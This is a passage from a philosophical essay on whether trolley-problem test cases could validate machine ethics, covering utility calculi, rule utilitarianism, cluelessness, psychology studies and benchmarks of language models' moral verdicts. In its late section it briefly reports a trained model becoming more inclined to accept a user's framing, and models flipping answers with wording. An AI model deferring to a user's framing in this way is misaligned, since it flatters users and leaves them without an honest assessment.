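| Years of life | 60 | 25 | Leave it |
| Years of life, discounted by 3 per cent a year | 27.7 | 22.9 | Leave it |
| Years of life, discounted by 5 per cent a year | 18.9 | 21.6 | Throw it |

Utilitarians have a reason to count years instead of lives. Under their principle of equal consideration, a benefit to one person matters just as much as a *similar* benefit to another, and 60 more years is not similar to 5. The last two rows apply Bentham's remark that a pleasure is worth less the more remote it is, though he gave no rate at which its value falls. At 3 per cent a year, the young man's distant decades are still worth enough to decide the case, but at 5 per cent they are not. Many later utilitarians have rejected this kind of discounting and hold that a good year is worth as much whenever it comes. If they are right, the answer is to leave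 the switch alone. The same figures reverse the answer to Footbridge if the man on the bridge is the one with 60 years left.

A utility calculus can depart from simple addition by giving priority to people who are worse off, so that a benefit counts for more the less well-being its recipient has had. This gives up the principle of equal consideration, so many philosophers classify it as close to utilitarianism rather than a form of it. Suppose that a child of nine is on the spur and would otherwise live to 81, and that the five people on the main track are all 64 and would also live to 81. The child stands to lose 72 years and the five stand to lose 17 each, or 85 in total, so a calculus that adds up years favours throwing the switch. A calculus can build in priority by taking the square root of each person's lifespan before adding. The square root rises more slowly as lifespan increases,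 so early years count for more than late ones. Each of the five loses √81 − √64, which is 1, for a total of 5. The child loses √81 − √9, which is 6, so the calculus now favours leaving the switch alone.

Risk matters most in Footbridge. Thomson stipulated that a heavy enough weight would stop the trolley, but someone standing on a real bridge could hardly be sure. Let p be the probability that the man's body stops it, and suppose that the push kills him either way. If you push him, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. If you do not, it is 5. Pushing therefore minimises expected deaths only when p is greater than 0.2. If p is 0.1, pushing leads to 5.5 expected deaths, so a utilitarian who counts lives should not push. For a utilitarian who counts years of life, the threshold for p is the number of years the man would lose divided by the total number the five would lose.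 If the man has 60 years left and the five have 40 each, the threshold is 0.3. If the five have only 5 years each, it is 2.4, so pushing him can never minimise the expected years lost.

These calculations use expected consequences. Classic utilitarians judged acts by their *actual* consequences, so on their view the push with a one in ten chance of working is right if it works, and a push with a nine in ten chance is wrong if it fails and six people die. A researcher who held this view would have to include the result in the case, because the probabilities alone would not be enough to write the answer key. Even a utilitarian who judges by expected consequences must say whose probabilities to use. If a machine misjudges the man's weight and puts p at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.9, standing still is right by the machine's estimate but wrong by the evidence.

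A very cautious agent might reject the averaging and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. When p is 0.9, pushing leads to only 1.5 expected deaths, but six people could die, whereas exactly five die if the agent stands still. The cautious agent would not push unless success were certain.

### Acts and rules

So far the calculus has scored each act by its own consequences, which is act utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians judge an act by a code of rules and choose the code by its consequences. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the greatest expected value if 90 per cent of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it.

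Suppose that on each of 100 occasions a trolley threatens five people, and a bystander on a bridge feels certain that pushing a stranger will stop it. People in an emergency are often wrong, so suppose that only 10 of the 100 pushes would work. If the moral code permits pushing, the 100 people who are pushed die, along with the 450 whom the other 90 pushes fail to save, for a total of 550. If the code forbids pushing, 500 people die, so on these figures forbidding it is better. When a push really would work, an act utilitarian would still have the bystander push, because four more people would survive, while a rule utilitarian would have her stand still, because the best code forbids pushing.

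An exception to a rule is worth adding only if people can recognise when it applies. An act utilitarian will suggest an exception that permits pushing when it is certain to work, but all 100 bystanders felt certain, so they would all have thought the exception applied to them.

Switch may differ in this respect, because a bystander can see where each track leads. If turning the trolley nearly always works, a code that permits it will save many lives. A rule utilitarian could then agree with the verdicts Thomson accepted in 1985, that you may throw the switch but may not push the man. Those verdicts would then be, at most, evidence against one form of utilitarianism. But the figures in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Until someone finds them, rule utilitarianism gives a less certain answer to Footbridge than act utilitarianism does, even when the case stipulates that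 the push will work.

The two theories would agree if the best code consisted of the single rule "always produce the best consequences". Hooker says in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that whether it does depends in part on whether accepting a moral theory involves consciously trying to use it. People who tried to calculate the consequences of every act would make mistakes, as the bystanders on the bridge did, and a code of simpler rules might serve them better. Whether Mill was a rule utilitarian is still controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* entry, so researchers who adopted "Mill's theory" would not yet know how to mark Footbridge.

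Some utilitarians think acts are only better or worse, depending on how much well-being they produce, with no sharp line between right and wrong. Researchers who agreed could still mark a machine on which option it ranked higher, but not on whether it called pushing permissible.

### What it takes to fix an answer key

Knowing that utilitarianism is true is therefore not enough to mark a trolley case. Two researchers who both accept it can mark opposite answers as correct in the case of the five old men and the young man, without either making an arithmetic mistake. LaCroix's footnote refers to *a* utility calculus, and the determination he asks for would have to show which one is correct.

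A fully specified utility calculus determines the correct answer once the case supplies the necessary facts. For a calculus that adds up expected years of life, these are how long each person would live under each option and how probable each outcome is. Trolley cases usually omit both the people's ages and the probabilities. LaCroix and Luccioni describe the people in Switch only as five individuals and one individual, all unable to move, and readers who think it obvious that five deaths are worse than one have tacitly assumed that each death is an equal loss.

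Much of the disagreement disappears if the case states that the six people have the same age, prospects and quality of life, that the outcomes are certain and that the choice affects nobody else. A utility calculus then favours acting in both Switch and Footbridge, whether it adds lives, adds years, applies discounting, gives priority to the worse off or avoids the worst outcome. A researcher could therefore mark the case without knowing which of these methods is correct, although a rule utilitarian might still disagree about Footbridge.

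### Consequences nobody can foresee

The utility calculus relies heavily on the stipulation that the choice affects nobody else. Real acts go on having consequences for as long as there is anyone to affect, and in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this is fatal to consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument in steps. Acts that affect which people will come to exist typically have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most morally significant acts are of this kind, and a very large number of seemingly insignificant acts contribute to such effects. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Trolley cases fit this description well. If you throw the switch, the five may go on to have children and the one will not,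 and a remote descendant of any of them could start a war or prevent one.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects the suggestion that an act's distant effects fade away like ripples on a pond. Her example is someone who helps an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child does in life is then a consequence of helping the old lady, and the act affects more people's identities in each generation.

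We also can't rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 after 100 steps to about 80 after 10,000. She concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another. So if the correct calculus scores acts by their actual consequences, nobody knows the right answer to Switch, although there is one.

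Greaves thinks that unforeseeable effects are much less of a problem when we judge acts by their expected consequences rather than their actual ones. For every story in which throwing the switch leads to a tyrant in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving it alone does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they don't affect which option has the higher expected value. That depends only on the foreseeable effects, which still favor saving the five over the one.

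Lenman had anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to assign equal probabilities when our evidence favours neither possibility. Applied without restriction, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, you can divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of a half, or list ten colours and give red a tenth. Greaves answers that the example refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that we clearly may use some form of it, as when we know nothing about a coin except that it is about to be tossed. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason argues that we cannot defend the principle independently but need it for practical reasoning of any kind, so consequentialists are no worse off than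 anyone else.

I find Greaves's reply convincing for tyrants and hurricanes, but she identifies a harder kind of case, in which we have reasons on both sides and do not know how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect people from malaria. Evaluators count the benefit to a child who lives for perhaps another 60 years, but not the effects of a larger population on everyone else. Those effects could be good or bad, and may add up to far more than the benefit to the child. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we cannot appeal to symmetry to justify giving good and bad effects equal probabilities.

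The same difficulty arises in Switch. Suppose all six people have 40 years left, so that throwing the switch produces a net gain of 160 years of life. Let e be the average effect on other people of each extra year someone lives, measured in the same unit. The total gain is 160 × (1 + e). If each extra year harms other people half as much as it benefits the person living it, e is −0.5, the gain is 80, and the answer is still to throw the switch. If e is below −1, the answer reverses. The usual answer to every other question about saving lives would reverse too, which makes such a value hard to believe, but Greaves holds that we can neither rule it out entirely nor be confident that it is correct.

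Greaves explores the idea that in such a situation a rational person should keep every set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, rather than settle on one. Throwing the switch may then have the higher expected value on some sets and the lower on others. Because the formula no longer gives a single number, the calculus needs another rule to determine which acts are permissible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

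Unlike someone who runs a charity, someone who writes a test can avoid this problem by stipulating that nobody off the tracks gains or loses anything, as a physics teacher can stipulate that a slope has no friction. The trolley case then has a determinate answer, but the answer key gives the right act for a situation that no agent will ever face. Whether the same act would be right in a similar situation that also affects descendants depends on whether Greaves's reply to Lenman succeeds. Duty-based theories face the problem too because, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences.

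### Utility for whom?

LaCroix and Luccioni raise a different objection. Even if someone has determined that utilitarianism is the objectively correct theory, they write, considerations of utility "will always be relative to some frame", and we must still ask whose utility we mean. LaCroix asked the same question in 2022, after remarking that it is not obvious how to calculate the future utility that a doctor's life will generate and a criminal's will not.

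Whether the calculus favors saving the doctor depends partly on how much she would help her patients, whose well-being counts like everybody else's. Suppose she is alone on the spur with 30 years left to live, and the five people on the main track have 20 years each. If nobody else is affected, throwing the switch saves 100 years of life and loses 30. If she would go on to add 100 years to her patients' lives, throwing it loses 130. The word "doctor" isn't enough to estimate how many years she would add, but test writers can specify the number in the case.

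Under an impartial theory, everyone's utility counts, so the answer key does not depend on who is asking. LaCroix and Luccioni observe that customers may prefer a car that always puts its passenger first, and that a company then has an incentive to sell them one. That company would be maximising its customers' utility, which is not utilitarianism. Under a utilitarian answer key, a passenger's year of life would have the same weight as a pedestrian's, and the company's car would be wrong whenever it sacrificed five people to save one similar person inside.

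A utilitarian must also say who counts as "everyone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes classic utilitarianism as concerned with "all people or sentient beings", two groups that differ greatly in size. Visitors to the Moral Machine were asked to choose between humans and pets. Suppose a car must hit either a woman with 40 years left to live or five dogs with 10 years each. If only people count, the car should spare the woman. If a dog's year counts as much as a person's, the dogs would lose 50 years and the car should spare them. If a dog's year counts half as much, their loss is equivalent to 25 human years and the car should spare the woman.

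People who do not yet exist raise the same question. Suppose the person on the spur is 25, has 60 years left and would have three children who each lived to 80. The five on the main track have 15 years left each and will have no more children. A utilitarian who counts only people who already exist compares 75 years with 60 and throws the switch. One who also counts the lives of future children compares 75 years with 300 and leaves it alone. LaCroix and Luccioni are therefore right that showing utilitarianism to be correct would leave a question open, but the question is which version is correct, and it could have a single true answer. Much of the disagreement about abortion, the debate for which Foot invented the runaway tram, is about who counts, and a method for adding up well-being does not settle that.

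## Whether trolley answers would identify a reliable utilitarian

Suppose researchers have a true utility calculus that specifies who counts and how much, and their cases state everyone's age, prospects and chances. The correct answers are to throw the switch and to push the man, and a machine that does both gets full marks. These marks are useful only if the machines that earn them also do what the calculus requires in hospitals and on roads. This depends on the last two conditions for validation by test cases, which are that the answers indicate the property the testers want to certify and that success carries over to other cases.

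### The best utilitarian may refuse to push

Critics of act utilitarianism used to complain that nobody could follow it, because working out the consequences of every option would take too long. In a 1971 article, the philosopher R. Eugene Bales replied that they had confused a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Act utilitarianism could be the correct criterion even if nobody could use it as a procedure. Similarly, the best investment is the one that will return the most, but someone who tries to pick it every morning will probably end up poorer than someone who buys an index fund and keeps it.

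Peter Railton applied the idea to character in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, although the fare would do more good if he gave it to a charity that digs wells. The trip is wrong by a consequentialist criterion. But Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda to give the money away instead, and he might then do less good over his whole life. A consequentialist could therefore still want Juan to stay as he is.

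In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an archangel, who knows everything relevant, has no biases and can always work out the best act, and a "prole", who cannot think like this at all and lives by simple principles. Real people are a mixture of the two. When calm, they can ask which principles would do the most good if people absorbed them, and the rest of the time they should follow those principles out of habit. Hare thought the principles should suit the situations people are likely to meet. He was therefore not much troubled by utilitarianism's shocking implications in far-fetched cases, since well-brought-up people ought to find them shocking.

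A person with this upbringing will recoil from shoving a stranger off a bridge, and probably won't do it even on the one occasion when it would save five people. Rule utilitarians can say that she is right to refuse, but act utilitarians must say that she is wrong and score her answer as a mistake, even though her refusal comes from the character they would want her to have.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a tester. Suppose that over its working life, a machine will meet 10 situations in which killing one person would save five, and 200 that look the same but in which the death would save nobody. If the machine is willing to sacrifice people, it saves a net 4 lives in each genuine case, or 40 altogether, but loses one life each time it mistakes a false case for a genuine one.

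| Machine | Answer to Footbridge | Mark | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sacrifices anyone | Stand still | Wrong | 0 |
| Sacrifices, and misreads 5 per cent of false cases | Push | Right | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Sacrifices, and misreads 50 per cent of false cases | Push | Right | 40 − 100 = −60 |

The worst of the three machines passes the test, and the machine that fails does better than it by 60 lives. The footbridge case cannot distinguish between the two machines that push, because it stipulates that the man's weight will stop the trolley. Such stipulations gave the case a determinate answer, but they also mean the machine does not have to find out whether the sacrifice would work. On these figures, its whole record depends on how well it does that.

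Hare recommended simple principles because human beings are hasty, ignorant and inclined to make exceptions for themselves. A machine might be closer to his "archangel", an ideal reasoner without these faults. If it misread fewer than 20 per cent of the false cases, a policy of sacrificing would save lives overall, and a machine that always refused would be the worse utilitarian. But the machine's answer to Footbridge would be the same whether its error rate was 5 per cent or 50, so the tester would have to measure that rate some other way.

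The result also depends on whether testers ask which act is right or what the agent would do. Someone who had absorbed both Hare's theory and the upbringing he recommends might say that pushing would be the right act but that she would never do it. She would pass a test of whether she knows the criterion and fail a test of how she is disposed to act, so a researcher who treats the two questions as interchangeable will not know what a high score means.

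### What the answers indicate about people

Psychologists usually assess a test's construct validity by checking whether its scores correlate with other signs of the property it is supposed to measure, and not with things that property should exclude. If willingness to push reflects an impartial concern for everyone's good, people who would push should also be more generous than average to distant strangers, and they should not be unusually callous.

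In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported that people with more antisocial traits, such as psychopathy, were more willing to accept sacrifices in these dilemmas. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 194 Americans recruited online. Participants read four dilemmas, including Footbridge, said whether one should make the sacrifice, and rated how wrong it would be. They also filled in questionnaires on psychopathy and empathy, and rated six cases of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by about $3,000 a year.

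Endorsing the sacrifices correlated modestly with psychopathy (r = 0.29) and with leniency towards the misconduct (r = 0.25). Psychopathy accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in answers, so it would be unfair to suspect everyone who would push. But a measure of moral concern should correlate negatively with both. Psychopathy explained only part of the link with leniency. After the team controlled for it, people who thought the sacrifices less wrong were still slightly more lenient (r = −0.16), although the link between endorsing the sacrifices and leniency was no longer significant.

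Kahane and colleagues acknowledged that a sincere utilitarian might also care less than other people about expense accounts. So in further studies they used measures that a utilitarian should do well on, including giving money to people in poor countries, refusing to favour compatriots over foreigners, and identifying with humanity as a whole. Willingness to sacrifice was either unrelated or negatively related to these measures, according to the summary in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018).

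*Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that an egoist, like a utilitarian, weighs costs against benefits and thinks little of conventional rules. It adds that ordinary people become more willing to sacrifice someone when they stand to gain from it themselves. Their answers also depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, strangers or relatives. For an impartial utilitarian, none of these factors should matter unless they change the amount of well-being at stake.

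The 2018 paper proposed that utilitarian thinking in ordinary people has two separate dimensions. Impartial beneficence is the willingness to promote everyone's good equally, even when that requires self-sacrifice. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. A consistent utilitarian is high in both, but trolley cases test only instrumental harm. Someone who would push a stranger off the bridge to save others might be unwilling to sacrifice their own life for them.

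The psychologist Paul Conway and his colleagues replied in 2018 with a method called process dissociation. It adds dilemmas in which causing the harm does *not* lead to the better outcome, so that people who care about outcomes and people who are averse to harm should all refuse. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer, and D the probability that aversion to harm determines it when concern for outcomes does not. The person then refuses

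- with probability U + (1 − U) × D when the harm makes things worse, and
- with probability (1 − U) × D when the harm saves more people.

The difference between the two probabilities is U. Suppose Anna refuses in 90 per cent of the cases where harm makes things worse and in 50 per cent of the standard dilemmas. Her U is 0.4 and her D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben refuses in 50 per cent and 30 per cent respectively, so his U is 0.2 and his D is about 0.38. Ben looks like the better utilitarian on a trolley test, because he accepts 70 per cent of the sacrifices in the standard dilemmas and Anna accepts only 50 per cent. But he is half as likely as Anna to decide by outcomes, and he accepts more sacrifices because he minds hurting people much less.

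In an exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway writes that people with psychopathic traits resemble Ben. They score low on aversion to harm and, to a lesser degree, on concern for outcomes. People who care a great deal about being moral score high on both. Standard dilemmas hide this pattern because they set the two inclinations against each other and allow only one answer.

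Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that process dissociation assumes what it is supposed to test. Its equations treat one answer as the one that concern for outcomes always produces, and they do not allow for mistakes. Someone who tries to save the most lives and miscalculates therefore counts as not having tried. A true utility calculus would remove part of this difficulty, because researchers would know which answer has the best outcome. They still would not know how a person arrived at that answer, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would also push half the time.

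Utilitarianism judges whether an act is right regardless of its motive, so if pushing is right, a psychopath who pushes for fun acts rightly. Testers still need to know about motives to predict what the same agent will do when the one person is a stranger and the five are a nuisance, or when the sacrifice would help nobody. Conway and Kahane disagree about how useful trolley research is, but they agree that willingness to push does not reveal a person's moral theory, even though philosophers who call themselves consequentialists accept such sacrifices more often than other philosophers do. Conway recommends looking at patterns across many varied dilemmas. The easiest improvement for a tester would be to add cases where the sacrifice would not produce a better outcome.

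### What people say and what they do

All these studies rely on what people say about imaginary cases. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets published *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, an experiment that made the choice seem real. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful electric shock, but pressing a button would direct the shock to the single mouse instead. The participants did not know that the shocks were fake. The button was pressed by 84 per cent of those who faced the cages, while 66 per cent of those who only read about the situation said they would press it.

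The participants had also answered hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt while deciding.

This study is a limited test of a broad claim. The shocks would not have killed the mice, and the choice resembled Switch more than Footbridge. Because 84 per cent of people did the same thing, there was also little variation for any questionnaire to predict. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene published a reply accusing the team, in its title, of overlooking evidence and of misunderstanding "what trolley dilemmas do best". In their view, researchers designed the dilemmas to expose the mental processes behind moral judgement, not to forecast behaviour. That may well justify using trolley cases in psychology, but it does not help someone who wants to certify a machine, because the purpose of certification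 is to forecast behaviour.

People are known to judge a trolley case differently depending on the role of the person who has to act. In earlier work, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that this effect reversed when they moved the same structure of choice into a more familiar setting. A utility calculus cannot explain the reversal if the numbers stay the same.

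### Whether a language model has a stable answer

The human findings may not apply to machines. In people, psychopathy correlates with willingness to push because of how people feel about hurting each other, and that correlation may not hold in software. Testers have to measure machines separately, and with language models they first have to establish that a model gives the same answer when asked twice.

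Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 language models the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartial beneficence and instrumental harm on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model responded to every statement ten times in each of six formats. The answers were consistent enough to interpret in 25 of 30 measurements. A sample of 282 people had averaged 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. Most models scored higher than people on beneficence (Gemma 1.1 scored 6.14) and lower on harm (Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 1.53). The larger models were closer to people on beneficence, and some scored below them.

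A model with high beneficence and low tolerance of harm is the opposite of the callous person who pushes. It would fail Footbridge but might still do a great deal of good by utilitarian standards, for example by advising people on charitable giving. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and agreeing with general statements differs from choosing in a particular case. Still, the split between the two dimensions is a reason not to infer beneficence from tolerance of harm, or the reverse, in machines as in people.

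Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found less stability when they varied the question. Models had a stronger omission bias (a tendency to favour harm from inaction over harm from action) than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question asked about the opposite action. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum. A comparison of models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, suggested that fine-tuning was the likely source.

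The utilitarian answer is to act in both Switch and Footbridge, so a preference for inaction matters a good deal here. A program that always recommends acting would get both right. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* similarly criticizes research on people because trolley-type dilemmas confound moral principle with action and inaction.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) separate the two by asking about each situation twice. In one example, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In the first version, he will do it only if you tell him to, and the question is whether to tell him. In the second, he will do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who answers no both times has no settled view about the deer and prefers not to intervene.

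Across 218 such pairs, the share of double refusals ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Despite its low omission bias, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended intervening in *both* versions of 23 per cent of the pairs, the highest share of the eight models. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, with the same preferred outcome in 84 per cent. Lee and colleagues had selected situations on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate of double refusal was about 30 per cent in these, compared with 17 per cent in a random sample from the full collection. The inconsistency was therefore worse in contested cases, such as trolley cases.

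Irrelevant material can also change the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages on subjects such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. In ambiguous dilemmas, the passages shifted the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In easy cases, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the decent option. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect. However, three of the four models in the main experiments were very small, and the answers of the fourth, GPT-4.1, shifted less.

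We can't yet conclude that models have no moral views to test. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 established dilemmas. He varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels independently to tell which of them affected the answers. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on a scale that ends at −1. Nearly all of this bias came from favouring the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but it favoured affirmative verdicts whatever words expressed them.

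Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The decisions also matched the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models did have fairly stable positions, which a yes-or-no question had obscured. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) likewise argues that pessimistic results often come from asking in the wrong way, though its evidence concerns the considerations that models can list, not their verdicts.

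Many answers to varied wordings of a trolley case may reveal a real tendency, whereas one answer to one wording is very weak evidence of it. The tendency could still be a bad one. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it for arguments that it judged to be good. The model became more consistent, in that swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But it also became slightly worse at matching fables to their morals, falling from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and more inclined to accept a user's framing of a problem.

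### Rare situations

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that ethics benchmarks would fail even if moral realism were true and there were right answers to record, because of what they call the long-tail problem. A machine in the real world may meet an unlimited variety of situations. Uncommon ones are harder to collect for training than common ones, and no dataset can contain them all. Yet any situation with a probability above zero will eventually occur if the machine is used for long enough. Developers can generate artificial examples or patch particular failures, but neither method covers every situation. For example, after Google's photo software labelled two African Americans as gorillas, the company removed the label, which stopped that error without teaching the software to recognise people.

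Most of this is true of machines that make no moral decisions. Programs that play chess, read X-rays or control lifts also encounter situations that were not in their training data. LaCroix and Luccioni are aware of this, but say that the consequences differ. In an unfamiliar position, a chess program can at worst lose a game, whereas an unfamiliar situation on the road can kill someone. But that is a difference in stakes. An unforeseen combination of faults in a nuclear reactor can kill people too, and nobody infers that testing reactors is incoherent.

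A finite test can also support conclusions about cases it does not include. If a machine fails in a proportion p of situations, its chance of passing all of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, this chance is about 5 per cent. A machine that passes 3,000 random cases therefore probably fails less often than once in 1,000, including in situations that nobody has thought of. However, a fleet of cars that made a million such decisions a day could still fail hundreds of times a day, and the estimate holds only while the mixture of situations stays the same.

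The limitation is more serious under a utility calculus, which weights failures by the harm they do. A failure that occurs once in a million decisions and kills 10,000 people causes an average of one death per hundred decisions. A failure that occurs once in a thousand decisions and kills one person causes a tenth as many deaths. A random sample of 3,000 cases would almost certainly miss the more harmful failure. LaCroix and Luccioni have a serious point here, but it concerns catastrophes, and engineers address it by deliberately looking for dangerous cases instead of relying on a random sample.

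Trolley cases could serve as that kind of deliberate search only if someone showed that whatever makes a machine push the man also governs how it allocates beds or brakes for cyclists. Car makers can learn about ordinary collisions by driving cars into concrete blocks, which few customers ever do, because the same physics governs both. In people, the corresponding link between sacrificing others and caring about everyone is weak or absent. Trolley cases are also not a random sample of a machine's situations, so a perfect score on them gives no estimate of how often it will fail at work.

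Moral tests could be harder than others because a small change to a case can reverse the right answer, and without a settled theory testers do not know which changes to try. Thomson, for example, wondered whether an extra loop of track could matter, a kind of question nobody would ask about a tumour scan. An established utility calculus would remove this difficulty by identifying the facts that matter. Testers could vary those facts across thousands of cases, compute every answer, and keep marking the machine's decisions after it was in use. Like any machine with a camera, it could still mistake a child for a bag of leaves, even if it applied the right theory about children.

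## What duty-based theories would have to settle

Suppose someone established a duty-based (deontological) theory instead of a utility calculus. Most of these theories contain what Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, calls a side constraint on harming people. A side constraint takes priority over the better outcome, so we may pursue that outcome only in ways that respect the constraint. Many people who accept such a constraint also think the bystander in Switch may kill the workman on the spur, so they have to explain which killings the constraint forbids.

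The hardest test of duty-based explanations is Loop, Thomson's variant in which the side track rejoins the main line and only the workman's body stops the trolley from reaching the five people.

### Duties not to harm and duties to help

Foot generally ranked negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, above positive duties to help people, in which she included acts of charity. In her view, even a parent with starving children may not commit murder to feed them.

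On this view, the answer depends on who controls the trolley. Foot's driver will kill five people if he does not steer away, so he must steer. The bystander in Switch will kill nobody if he does nothing, so throwing the switch would mean injuring one person to help five, which Foot's ranking of duties forbids. The ranking also forbids turning the trolley in Loop and pushing the man in Footbridge, for the same reason.

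Test writers can easily miss the difference between the driver's problem and Switch. LaCroix and Luccioni describe a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill the person inside, and call this functionally equivalent to a trolley problem. For Foot, it would be equivalent to the driver's problem, since a car that stays on course drives into five people. Anyone who copied her answer for Switch into a test for cars would mark swerving as forbidden, when she would consider it required.

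Kamm thinks that Foot's ranking lets drivers do too much. Suppose the driver can save the five only by pressing a button that tips a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He will kill either five people or one, so by Foot's reasoning he should press it. Kamm thinks pressing it is as wrong as cutting up a healthy patient for his organs. Thomson raised a similar difficulty in 1985 with a surgeon whose own carelessness has poisoned five patients. If they die, he will have killed them, yet he still must not kill a healthy visitor for the organs they need. A defender of Foot can answer that the surgeon has already done what will kill the five, and that the principle covers only choices between two future killings. This answer does not resolve Kamm's case, because both of the driver's possible killings are still in the future.

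### Double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry quotes an exact version of the doctrine by Joseph Mangan from 1949, on which a person may perform an act with a good effect and a bad one if four conditions all hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
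4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Turning a trolley is morally indifferent in itself. In Switch, the bystander intends to save the five, the trolley's departure is enough to save them, and five lives are a serious enough reason to allow one death. An essay in the New Statesman (2025) defends this explanation and considers what would happen if the person on the spur escaped in time. The plan would still work. In Footbridge, the plan would fail if the man escaped, because the five are saved only if the trolley hits him. The third condition therefore rules out pushing him, and it rules out turning the trolley in Loop for the same reason.

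Someone who pushed the man could object that she needs only his weight on the track and would be delighted if he survived. Foot discussed a similar excuse from explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blast him out with dynamite, then say they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot expected defenders of double effect to reject the excuse, but to have considerable difficulty saying how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it.

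The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the difficulty by replacing intended harm with intended involvement. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because doing so serves the agent's purpose. The agent does this in both Footbridge and Loop, whether or not anyone wants the man dead. Quinn requires a stronger justification for involving people in this way than for harming them as a side effect, but he does not ban it absolutely. His version therefore leaves open whether saving five lives is a strong enough justification.

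Even the verdict on Switch is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anscombe upheld double effect but denied that it permits anyone to turn the trolley. The entry also lists Foot's 1985 work among the defences of double effect as a principle behind our judgements, so a researcher who wanted to use "Foot's theory" would have to specify which year's version they meant.

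### Using a person merely as a means

Kant commanded us to treat humanity always as an end and "never merely as a means". *Never Merely as a Means* points out that the rule does not prohibit using people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has agreed to it. LaCroix and Luccioni leave out "merely" when they explain the rule in a footnote, and without that word the rule would make taking a taxi wrong.

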